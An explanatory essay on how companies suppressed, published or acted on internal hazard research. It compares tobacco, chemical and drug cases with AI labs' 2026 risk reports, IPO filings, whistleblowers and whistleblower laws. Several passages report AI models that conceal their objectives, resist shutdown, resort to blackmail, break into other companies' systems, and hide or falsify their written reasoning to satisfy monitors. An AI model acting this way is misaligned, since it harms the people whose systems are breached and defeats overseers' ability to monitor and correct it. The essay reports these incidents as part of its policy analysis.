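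The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2 or so uncertain. That uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic's models have reached one of the danger thresholds in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the later report and thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

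Anthropic had shown METR the full report and allowed it to discuss the difference, so outsiders learned of the company's private estimate within three months, compared with decades for Kehoe's private warning to Ethyl's executives.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October. Securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the risks to its business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The section takes up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

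Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes more specific warnings. Claude performs a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. The company also acknowledged that models could resist shutdown and even resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company cited its recent cybersecurity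 incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

Anthropic has been frank, unlike Exxon's executives, who told the public that climate models were too uncertain to act on. Its frankness also requires fairly little sacrifice. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, but they will find it harder to complain about one it described at length, so a company has good reason to list every possible risk. Such a list does not show how likely each risk is.

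Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had written little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. METR had studied the use of AI to build better AI as a source of risk. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic presented this process as central to its business and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at it.

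### Google's publication review

In 2020 Google introduced a review of research on "sensitive topics". Reuters reported in December that scientists had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One draft paper raised concerns that recommendation systems, which choose what YouTube users see next, can spread disinformation. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version said that the systems can promote accurate information.

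Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the same month in a dispute over another paper, which she had co-written. It described risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on reducing these problems. A scientific reviewer might raise the same sort of objection, but authors can usually respond to a reviewer by revising the paper. The paper appeared in 2021.

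In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules again. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models. One current employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had also blocked one on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

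### The Gemini incident and the two companies compared

In May 2026 a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. Google confirmed this only in September, about four months later, after press coverage. Anthropic announced its own incidents after a search it had chosen to make, though it did so almost as long after its first break-in. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had published reports of similar incidents, and Anthropic had urged other developers to search their own tests.

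Both companies let outsiders examine their models. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and commissioned assessments from several private firms. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic then published specific terms for what the evaluator METR may see and publish.

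Neither company publishes everything its staff know. Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence behind METR's findings and the full August risk report, and in July, to protect the victims, it withheld most of the transcripts of its break-ins. Readers of METR's reports know roughly what is missing because METR had the right to list the redactions. Google has not released all its test results for Gemini 3 Pro, and outsiders learned about the papers it blocked only because employees talked to reporters.

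## Employees who made the research public

The Google DeepMind staff who told reporters about blocked papers were anonymous. Other insiders have gone public under their own names, and their legal risk depended largely on how they did it. The table compares five cases, with the delay measured from when the company had the information.

| Insider | Route | Company had the information | Public got it | Delay |
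|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, Philip Morris | Testimony to Congress | 1983 | 1994 | 11 years |
| Merrell Williams, Brown & Williamson | Copied documents | 1963, for the best-known document | 1994 | 31 years |
| Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson | Television interview and deposition | 1989–1993 | 1996 | 3 to 7 years |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Complaints to a regulator, and documents to the press | 2019 | 2021 | 2 years |
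| Kris Hansen, 3M | Interview | 1997 | 2024 | 27 years |

### Five ways of going public

DeNoble and Mele took little legal risk when they testified about their nicotine research. In April 1994 Philip Morris released them from their secrecy agreements at the request of Henry Waxman's congressional subcommittee, and they testified later that month. Philip Morris had less to keep secret by then, because Waxman had already released DeNoble and Mele's unpublished paper.

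Philip Morris had closed the two men's laboratory ten years earlier. According to Salon, it had offered DeNoble double his salary and $2 million to spend in his first year. He later worked for pharmaceutical firms. At the time of the testimony, the Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to regulate nicotine as a drug. It claimed that power in 1996, lost it in the Supreme Court in 2000 and received it from Congress in 2009.

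Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, smuggled out copies of Brown & Williamson documents that he was sorting for use in lawsuits. In 1993 the firm sued him, and a judge ordered him not to disclose what he had taken. The documents still reached Congress, the New York Times and Stanton Glantz the following year. In one of them, from 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

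Williams also accepted help, including a house, from a lawyer who was suing the tobacco companies, which made it easy for Brown & Williamson to portray him as a thief who had profited from its papers. But readers did not have to trust him, because they could read the company's own words.

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. His evidence was mainly his own testimony, so the company attacked his character. Its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on him, but the Wall Street Journal found scant or contradictory evidence for many of its serious allegations. Wigand had signed a strict confidentiality agreement to keep his family's health insurance. CBS at first held back his 1995 interview with *60 Minutes* because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue.

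That November Wigand gave a deposition (sworn testimony outside court) in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. A Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose confidential information, so he risked jail when he returned home. The Wall Street Journal published the deposition in January 1996, and CBS then broadcast the full interview. Wigand, who had earned about $300,000 a year, had become a schoolteacher making about a tenth of that, and his marriage ended. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against him as part of the 1997 settlement talks. Mississippi settled that July for more than $3 billion.

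Frances Haugen had much better legal protection. Before Facebook's research on Instagram became public, her lawyers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company had misled investors. Federal rules bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The rules do not clearly protect someone who gives the same documents to a newspaper, as Haugen also did, but Facebook did not sue her. She said she could manage without a job because she had made money from cryptocurrency.

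Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first articles about its internal research, and states sued two years later. The research probably came out quickly in large part because Frances Haugen copied the documents while she still worked at Facebook, so nobody had to wait for a lawsuit to make them public.

3M had already published Kris Hansen's PFAS measurements and settled with the water systems when she described her work to ProPublica. Her account added that managers had doubted her results and that nobody had told her about 3M's own finding from the 1970s. She faced little obvious legal danger, but her account came too late to affect 3M's decision to stop making PFOS.

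### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused because the promise would have lasted for life, and that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

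A confidentiality agreement, like the one DeNoble signed, covers a company's information. A former employee bound by one could call the company reckless but could not reveal an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement agreement can also forbid criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

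- stop banning criticism over risks
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- let staff discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

After OpenAI's retreat, former staff could criticise the company but still could not reveal confidential information. This may partly explain why employees who spoke out in 2026 shared more opinions than documents.

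Current employees also have reason to worry about their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues with similar concerns can tell which account is right.

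### What AI employees disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* quotes her view that OpenAI's principles "may already be" eroding. The advertising plans were public, so her essay was mainly a prediction by someone who knew the company well.

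That same week Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned, writing in a letter, "The world is in peril." He also wrote that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's values really guided its actions. This second statement is closer to evidence because it describes what he had seen at work, but he gave no example, so nobody outside the company could check it and Anthropic could not answer it.

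On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a thread that drew more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees receive no stock until they have been there for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he already owned, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned.

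Coxon's most useful disclosure was his claim that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that colleagues at Anthropic had called the next year or two "crunch time". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff held these fears. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at ">10%" and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* misreported his estimate as under 10 per cent.

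Hubinger's reply confirms what people at Anthropic fear, but not that they are right. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction. When Axios asked Coxon whether he had seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, he said he had not, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually lead it to do so. DeNoble, by contrast, could describe an experiment that other scientists were able to repeat.

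Coxon's post still influenced the debate. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how Dario Amodei's call for slower development followed it. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by their models over the summer, so it is hard to say how much the resignation mattered. Scripps News reported that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July urging the government to regulate the technology, over 100 times as many as signed the 2024 letter.

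The November report by Mills, based on more than two dozen sources, is more specific. The sources said that the most advanced unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If true, this would be an important finding, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss dangerous behaviour when the model writes down something else.

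Test records could confirm or refute these factual claims, but outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or judge how close each unnamed source was to the work. Some of the people Mills quoted on whether to keep training new models were outside the two companies.

The report also includes opinions. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some thought the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. This reply does not show whether the sources described the tests accurately.

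Congressman Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times UK. A hearing could help separate the two kinds of claim, because members could ask which test a witness had seen, what the model had done and who had the records. In 1994, Waxman's subcommittee could question DeNoble freely because Philip Morris had released him from his agreement.

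### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, contains the main state protections written for employees in the AI industry. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which are models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

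The law bars employers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of the law itself. According to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, it covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

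Suppose a test shows that a new model could help someone shut down a national power grid. SB 53 would treat the people who know about it differently:

- A safety researcher employed by the developer who tells the state attorney general has protection.
- A contractor who ran the same test and makes the same report has none.
- An engineer who trains models but is not responsible for managing their risks probably has none either.
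- A safety researcher who gives the result to a newspaper has none, because the law protects reports to authorities or within the company.

Coxon trained models, so the law probably wouldn't cover a person in his job. The law's threshold would also be hard to meet for harm that reaches people one at a time, such as a chatbot's bad answers to users in distress.

A September 2025 analysis by the California Legislature explains that AI developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Reporting a missed deadline may be easier for an employee than warning of a catastrophe, because it doesn't require a prediction. But according to the summary in the California bill, covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn of them.

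Other California employees still have the state's general whistleblower law, but it protects only reports of legal violations and excludes contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the law's narrower protection to late amendments. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. Opponents had written to the legislature strongly objecting to the early whistleblower provisions, but the released records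 do not show who secured the changes.

Lawyers disagree about what an employee who wins a case can receive. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* lists court orders, legal fees and damages for any harm suffered. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Staff may find this channel more useful than the right to sue after losing a job.

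### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken and no catastrophe is likely. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for government employees for decades.

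It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger before the company's breach of Hugging Face and warned the government. The scenario is plausible, because OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

Under the bill, employees could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would not pay rewards, unlike the SEC's programme for people who report securities fraud. It covers contractors as well as employees, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but Sayidali and colleagues describe protection for contractors as an improvement in a later version.

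Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the measure a better chance of a vote. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that on 1 December Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, Grassley or another member will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. It could still pass then, because the original bill has sponsors from both parties.

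A House proposal could also affect California's law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft with its own whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split it into separate bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the package would bring frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In November Trahan was revising the main safety bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

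## What decided whether findings were published, acted on or suppressed

Companies differed widely in which findings they held back and which they acted on. Exxon and Philip Morris both did research that concerned their main products, but Exxon published its climate research and Philip Morris withdrew its nicotine research. 3M gave up PFOA and PFOS, while DuPont built a plant so that it could keep using PFOA. The table lists circumstances that might explain these differences. Its last column shows, in order, whether the company studied the hazard, published the results, changed the product or process, and told authorities and the public the same thing.

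| Case | Who controlled publication | Revenue at stake | Substitute | Victims | Lawsuits at the time | Reporting duty | Could outsiders repeat the work? | Studied / published / changed / same story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl, leaded gasoline | University laboratory; sponsors could comment | Main product | Alcohol, benzene | Workers, public | No known role | Informal agreement | Yes, but few tried | Yes / yes / handling only / partly |
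| Philip Morris, nicotine and sidestream smoke | Managers and lawyers | Main product | None ready | Smokers, bystanders | Yes | None | Yes | Yes / mostly no / no / no |
| Exxon, climate | Company, but university partners were free | Main product | None at that scale | Everyone, later | None in the 1980s | None | Yes | Yes / yes / no / no |
| DuPont, PFOA | Company | About $1 billion a year | None ready | Workers, neighbours | None in 1984 | Yes | Partly | Yes / no / decades late / no |
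| 3M, PFOS | Company | About 2% of sales | Another PFAS | Workers, public | Few | Yes | With difficulty in 1975, easily by 1998 | Yes / partly, then yes / in 2000 / late |
| Chip makers, solvents | University teams | Very little | Related solvents | Workers | No known role | Unclear | Yes | Yes / yes / after a decade / mostly |
| Goodrich, vinyl chloride | Company for the deaths, industry for the rat study | Large | None, but a safer process | Workers | No known role | Not yet in force | Doctors could see the deaths | Yes / deaths only / yes / partly |
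| Merck, Vioxx | Company, with an outside monitoring board | $2.5 billion a year | Older painkillers | Patients | Mostly after withdrawal | Yes | Only with a large trial | Yes / incompletely / after four years / no |
| DuPont, CFCs | Outside scientists | Falling profits | Patented | Everyone | No known role | Hazard already public | Outsiders found it | Yes / yes / after 14 years / partly |
| Meta, teenagers' mental health | Company and lawyers | Main product | Design changes | Young users | Yes, by 2022 | None | Surveys yes, internal data no | Yes / mostly no / partly / disputed |

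The revenue column is rough because only 3M's 2 per cent is an actual share of revenue. "No known role" means that histories of the case do not mention lawsuits as a factor, although somebody may have sued.

### What decided publication

Control over publication explains the outcomes in several of the rows. Philip Morris's lawyers reviewed DeNoble's work and DuPont kept its animal data at Haskell, while university scientists ran the chip-worker studies and published them. But companies that could withhold a paper did not always do so. Exxon's in-house climate modellers needed the company's clearance to publish, and they got it. Freedom to publish also did not guarantee accuracy. Kehoe published hundreds of papers on lead and other hazards, and the public still had a false idea of how much lead was natural.

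Fear of lawsuits gave Philip Morris a motive to withdraw DeNoble's paper. Nobody was suing Exxon over the climate when it let its modellers publish. DuPont had no lawsuits over PFOA in 1984, but it clearly expected some. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, found that people inside the company called PFOA its "number one legal issue". Expected lawsuits therefore explain more cases than pending ones do. Fear of lawsuits is a less convincing explanation for why the chemical companies kept the vinyl chloride rat study confidential in 1973, since they had at least as much reason to fear new rules and bad publicity.

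A company also gains less from secrecy when outsiders can find the same thing. This helps to explain why 3M told the EPA about PFOS in blood in 1998 but had kept it from two university scientists in 1975. It also fits Exxon, whose results agreed with those of academic climate modellers. It does not fit Philip Morris, which kept DeNoble's results secret even though a federal agency already used his method and could have repeated his experiment. But the company most wanted to hide the fact that its own scientists had found these results, which no outside experiment could reveal.

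### What decided whether the product changed

Companies generally made cheap changes more readily than expensive ones. 3M gave up a small part of its sales, and the chip makers only had to switch solvents. Merck and Meta were exceptions. Merck withdrew Vioxx, while Meta put off hiding like counts by default for all teenagers, which would surely have cost far less.

Having a substitute made change affordable for a company but did not prompt the company to change. Midgley knew in 1922 that alcohol reduced engine knock, and DuPont identified a leading replacement for CFCs in 1976, 12 years before it agreed to stop making them. Goodrich had no substitute for vinyl chloride, so it reduced its workers' exposure to the gas.

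Companies tended to protect their own workers first. DuPont moved women away from PFOA, and it protected its staff from ortho-toluidine before it warned Goodyear. A company knows who its workers are, and its own doctors examine them. The memo from DuPont's 1984 meeting on PFOA contained assurances that employees' exposure was within the company's guidelines. Shapira and Zingales found nothing in it about acceptable exposure for the neighbours, whose tap water had prompted the meeting. Even workers could wait a long time for protection, as those in the vinyl chloride plants did.

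Shapira and Zingales used DuPont's files to reconstruct that decision. After the meeting, DuPont more than doubled production without reducing its emissions, although reducing them would have been relatively cheap.

"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" calculates that polluting could have been the most profitable choice even if DuPont's managers had foreseen a $1 billion penalty, provided they put the chance of detection and punishment below 19 per cent. The long delay made the penalty much less of a deterrent. DuPont began paying significant sums 33 years after the meeting, and $1 billion in 2017 was worth only about $100 million in 1984, which implies a discount rate of roughly 7 per cent a year.

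Nobody knows how likely the managers thought exposure was. Shapira and Zingales think the managers put the probability below 19 per cent, because it took several unlikely events to expose DuPont. That is plausible, but there may have been many other unlikely routes to exposure, which together could have made it fairly likely. The managers may also have worried less about the hazard than the company's scientists did. The memo recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure" and left out important findings.

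The duty to report findings only partly explains whether companies disclosed them. DuPont and 3M had the same duty from 1977, but both kept important findings from the EPA for years. Companies submitted thousands of overdue studies only after the agency limited the fines. Merck sent the FDA its VIGOR results within about three months, but the FDA already oversaw Vioxx and could expect to see the results of a large trial.

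Several companies acted only after outsiders reached conclusions that were hard to ignore. For Merck the outsiders were its trial's monitoring board, for DuPont the NASA panel on ozone, and for 3M the EPA. The table has no column for outside conclusions. They are a promising explanation for why companies acted, but the explanation comes from these same cases, so testing it independently would require others.

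### Why a company may prefer not to know

Every company in the table paid for research at some point, but many others may never have tested their products.

The law professor Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts rewarded manufacturers for not studying the harms of their products. Someone who sues over a cancer has to produce scientific evidence that the product can cause it. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, because it knows what is in the product and may be able to keep the formula secret. If it does no research, the plaintiff will probably lose, but if it finds a hazard, the plaintiff can use the results against it.

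Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed. But a manufacturer cannot be sure which court will hear its case, or whether a jury will think it did enough research. Wagner described the problem as "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

She distinguished questions that scientists cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid them to answer. An experiment to measure a one-in-a-million cancer risk would need millions of animals, which is impractical. A basic test for whether a chemical causes cancer in rats is feasible, and cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Courts made the plaintiff responsible for both kinds of gap in the evidence.

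Wagner's main evidence was a 1984 survey by the National Research Council. It found no toxicity information for about 80 per cent of some 48,500 ordinary industrial chemicals, and the chemicals made in the largest amounts were no better tested than the rest. The share was lower for products that generally need testing and approval before sale, at 38 per cent for pesticides and their ingredients and 25 per cent for drug ingredients. Wagner also looked at 43 little-studied chemicals. Patents typically mentioned a chemical ten to a thousand times as often as scientists had tested its toxicity, and the correlation between patents and long-term animal studies was only 0.09.

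The survey is good evidence that companies test more when the law requires it, but weaker evidence that lawsuits discourage testing. Companies have other reasons not to test, since a test costs money and rival makers of the same chemical benefit from it for free. Some companies may also have tested their chemicals without releasing the results, as Wagner acknowledged. DuPont's Haskell laboratory, for example, left most of its reports unpublished.

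Ignorance also protects a company from only some kinds of harm. Wagner excluded injuries that appear at once and rare diseases that point to a particular chemical. The liver cancer at Goodrich's plant was one of those rare diseases, so the company could not have escaped notice by not studying it.

Wagner (2004) later extended the argument to regulators, who may impose further rules on a company that assesses its own harms but leave alone one that doesn't. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) wrote that many companies had postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that courts depend on.

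Defence lawyers dispute how common the problem is. *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a Schachtman Law blog post, opposes having courts make companies pay for missing research. It argues that such proposals overlook existing regulation, especially the extensive testing of drugs, and that a single study of human disease rarely proves a cause. Both points are fair, but the first applies much better to Vioxx than to PFOA, which DuPont was already using when Congress passed the 1976 chemicals law.

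Disclosure rules can have a similar effect. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns $100 million if buyers learn it is safe, $20 million if they learn it is dangerous, and $50 million if they know nobody has tested it.

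If the law requires disclosure, a maker that tests will earn $60 million on average, so it will spend up to $10 million on the test. If the law lets it keep the results quiet, buyers become a little suspicious of silence, so a silent maker earns, say, $45 million. A maker that tests then earns $100 million if the news is good and $45 million if it is bad, an average of $72.5 million, so it will spend up to $27.5 million on the test.

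Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Buyers benefit when companies must disclose whatever they know, but companies learn more when they can hide bad findings, and they publish the good ones. They add that if a government could order exactly the right tests, it should also require disclosure.

The model covers harm to customers, who can decide not to buy. DuPont's neighbours drank PFOA without buying anything from it, and the company's silence gave them no reason to suspect a problem. The case for letting companies keep quiet is therefore weaker for pollution than for harm to customers.

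### A worked example

A small calculation can combine these incentives. Let p be the chance that a product is hazardous, q the chance that someone traces the harm to it, and L the company's liability if they do. Let c be the cost of fixing the hazard, m the added penalty for having known about it, and k the cost of the study.

If the product is hazardous and the company has not studied it, the company expects to pay qL. If it has found the hazard, it can choose the cheaper of two courses: fix the product for c, or keep selling it and expect to pay q(L + m). Studying therefore pays if

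p × [qL − min(c, q(L + m))] > k

Suppose p is 0.2, L is $1,000 million, c is $300 million, m is $500 million and k is $5 million. If q is 0.2, a hazard costs an ignorant company $200 million on average and an informed one $300 million. Doing the study therefore loses the company an average of $25 million, which is 0.2 × $100 million plus the study's $5 million cost. If q is 0.6, a hazard costs an ignorant company $600 million on average, while the fix costs $300 million, so doing the study gains the company an average of $55 million. The company breaks even when q is 0.325.

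| Situation | Gain or loss from studying |
|---|---|
| 20% chance of tracing the harm | −$25 million |
| 60% chance of tracing the harm | +$55 million |
| 20% chance, but the fix costs only $50 million | +$25 million |
| 20% chance, and no added penalty for knowing | −$5 million |
| 60% chance, but liability and penalty are worth a tenth as much because they come 33 years later | −$11 million |

A hazard that is cheap to fix resembles the chip makers' solvents, which were worth investigating even if few workers would ever have sued. Removing the penalty would make the study less costly, but a company that found the hazard would then keep selling the product. Doubling the penalty would not help either, as in the social media platform example.

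A reporting duty has much the same weakness as the penalty, because it applies only to what a company knows. Independent testing raises the chance of tracing the harm whether or not the company has looked for it.

The formula ignores the possibility that a study is wrong, and that a study finding no hazard can help sell a product or defend it in court. It also leaves out reputation, which may matter, though probably less when harm is slow. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time PFOA was in the news, the people involved in the 1980s had died, had retired or were not mentioned in the coverage.

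This explanation also leaves out conscience, which evidently mattered to Roger Cohen at Exxon and to DeNoble. Wagner wrote that, given how courts treated voluntary research on long-term hazards, it would be surprising if manufacturers ever did any. DuPont, Exxon and Philip Morris all did some, so the incentive to avoid such research is evidently strong in some cases and weak in others.

### What researchers have found across industries

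Academic work on corporate influence goes well beyond suppression. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science and its use in policy. They found five broad strategies:

- influencing which research scientists do and publish
- influencing how people interpret it
- spreading favourable messages through other organisations
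- shaping the rules by which governments use evidence
- building trust in the industry, or hiding its involvement

They divided these into 19 narrower strategies and found examples in eight sectors, including tobacco, chemicals, fossil fuels, drugs and gambling. In their model, the strategies all make favourable science more plentiful, credible, widely known and influential, and unfavourable science less so.

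A company can draw attention away from its product's harms without hiding any findings. Companies in all eight sectors funded "safe" research, which may be sound but focuses on something other than the product. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, a paper on teaching students about corporate influence, describes how the sugar industry paid for research into a vaccine against tooth decay, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. The tobacco companies' special projects worked similarly.

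Companies can also try to change what counts as proof. The tobacco industry promoted a rule that regulators should ignore any study in which exposure did not at least double the risk. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20 per cent and of heart disease by about 30 per cent, so regulators would have ignored studies that found these increases. Under the same rule, they would also have ignored the overall miscarriage results for chip workers at IBM and in the 14-company study, but not IBM's result for the women most exposed to the suspect solvents.

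Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in tobacco and 18 in chemicals, but only ten in gambling. They warn that the lower count is not evidence that gambling companies are more honest, because lawsuits have released far more documents from the other two industries. Their search, like Dong and Gagnon's, left out companies that found a hazard and dealt with it.

The model is therefore a good list of the ways companies try to influence science, but it cannot show how often they use them, or why Exxon published its findings while Philip Morris did not. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, which applied the model to a foundation funded by a tobacco company, calls for more studies to test and develop it. The paper on teaching students acknowledges that corporate money has also helped advance many branches of science.

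Legg and colleagues think the best remedy is to separate funding from control of the research. Italy, California and Thailand have used levies on the drug, tobacco or alcohol industries to pay for independent studies of those industries' products. This approach would address companies' control over publication. It could also make ignorance less useful to a company, which could no longer prevent a study by declining to pay for it.

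### How far a few cases can support causal claims

The table has ten cases and seven possible causes. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, so ten cases are too few to separate their effects. The causes also tend to occur together. For instance, a company's main product is usually hard to replace, and if it harms many customers it will attract many lawsuits. Most of the cases come from court records or scandals, which over-represent companies that let a harm continue.

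Comparisons within one company are more informative, because its history and culture stay roughly the same. Philip Morris approved a paper and then withdrew it within about seven months. DuPont protected its workers from PFOA but did not inform its neighbours. 3M kept quiet about PFOS in blood in 1975 and reported it in 1998. Even in these cases, more than one thing changed at a time. Between 1975 and 1998, for example, outside laboratories got better instruments and the EPA gained a legal right to 3M's findings.

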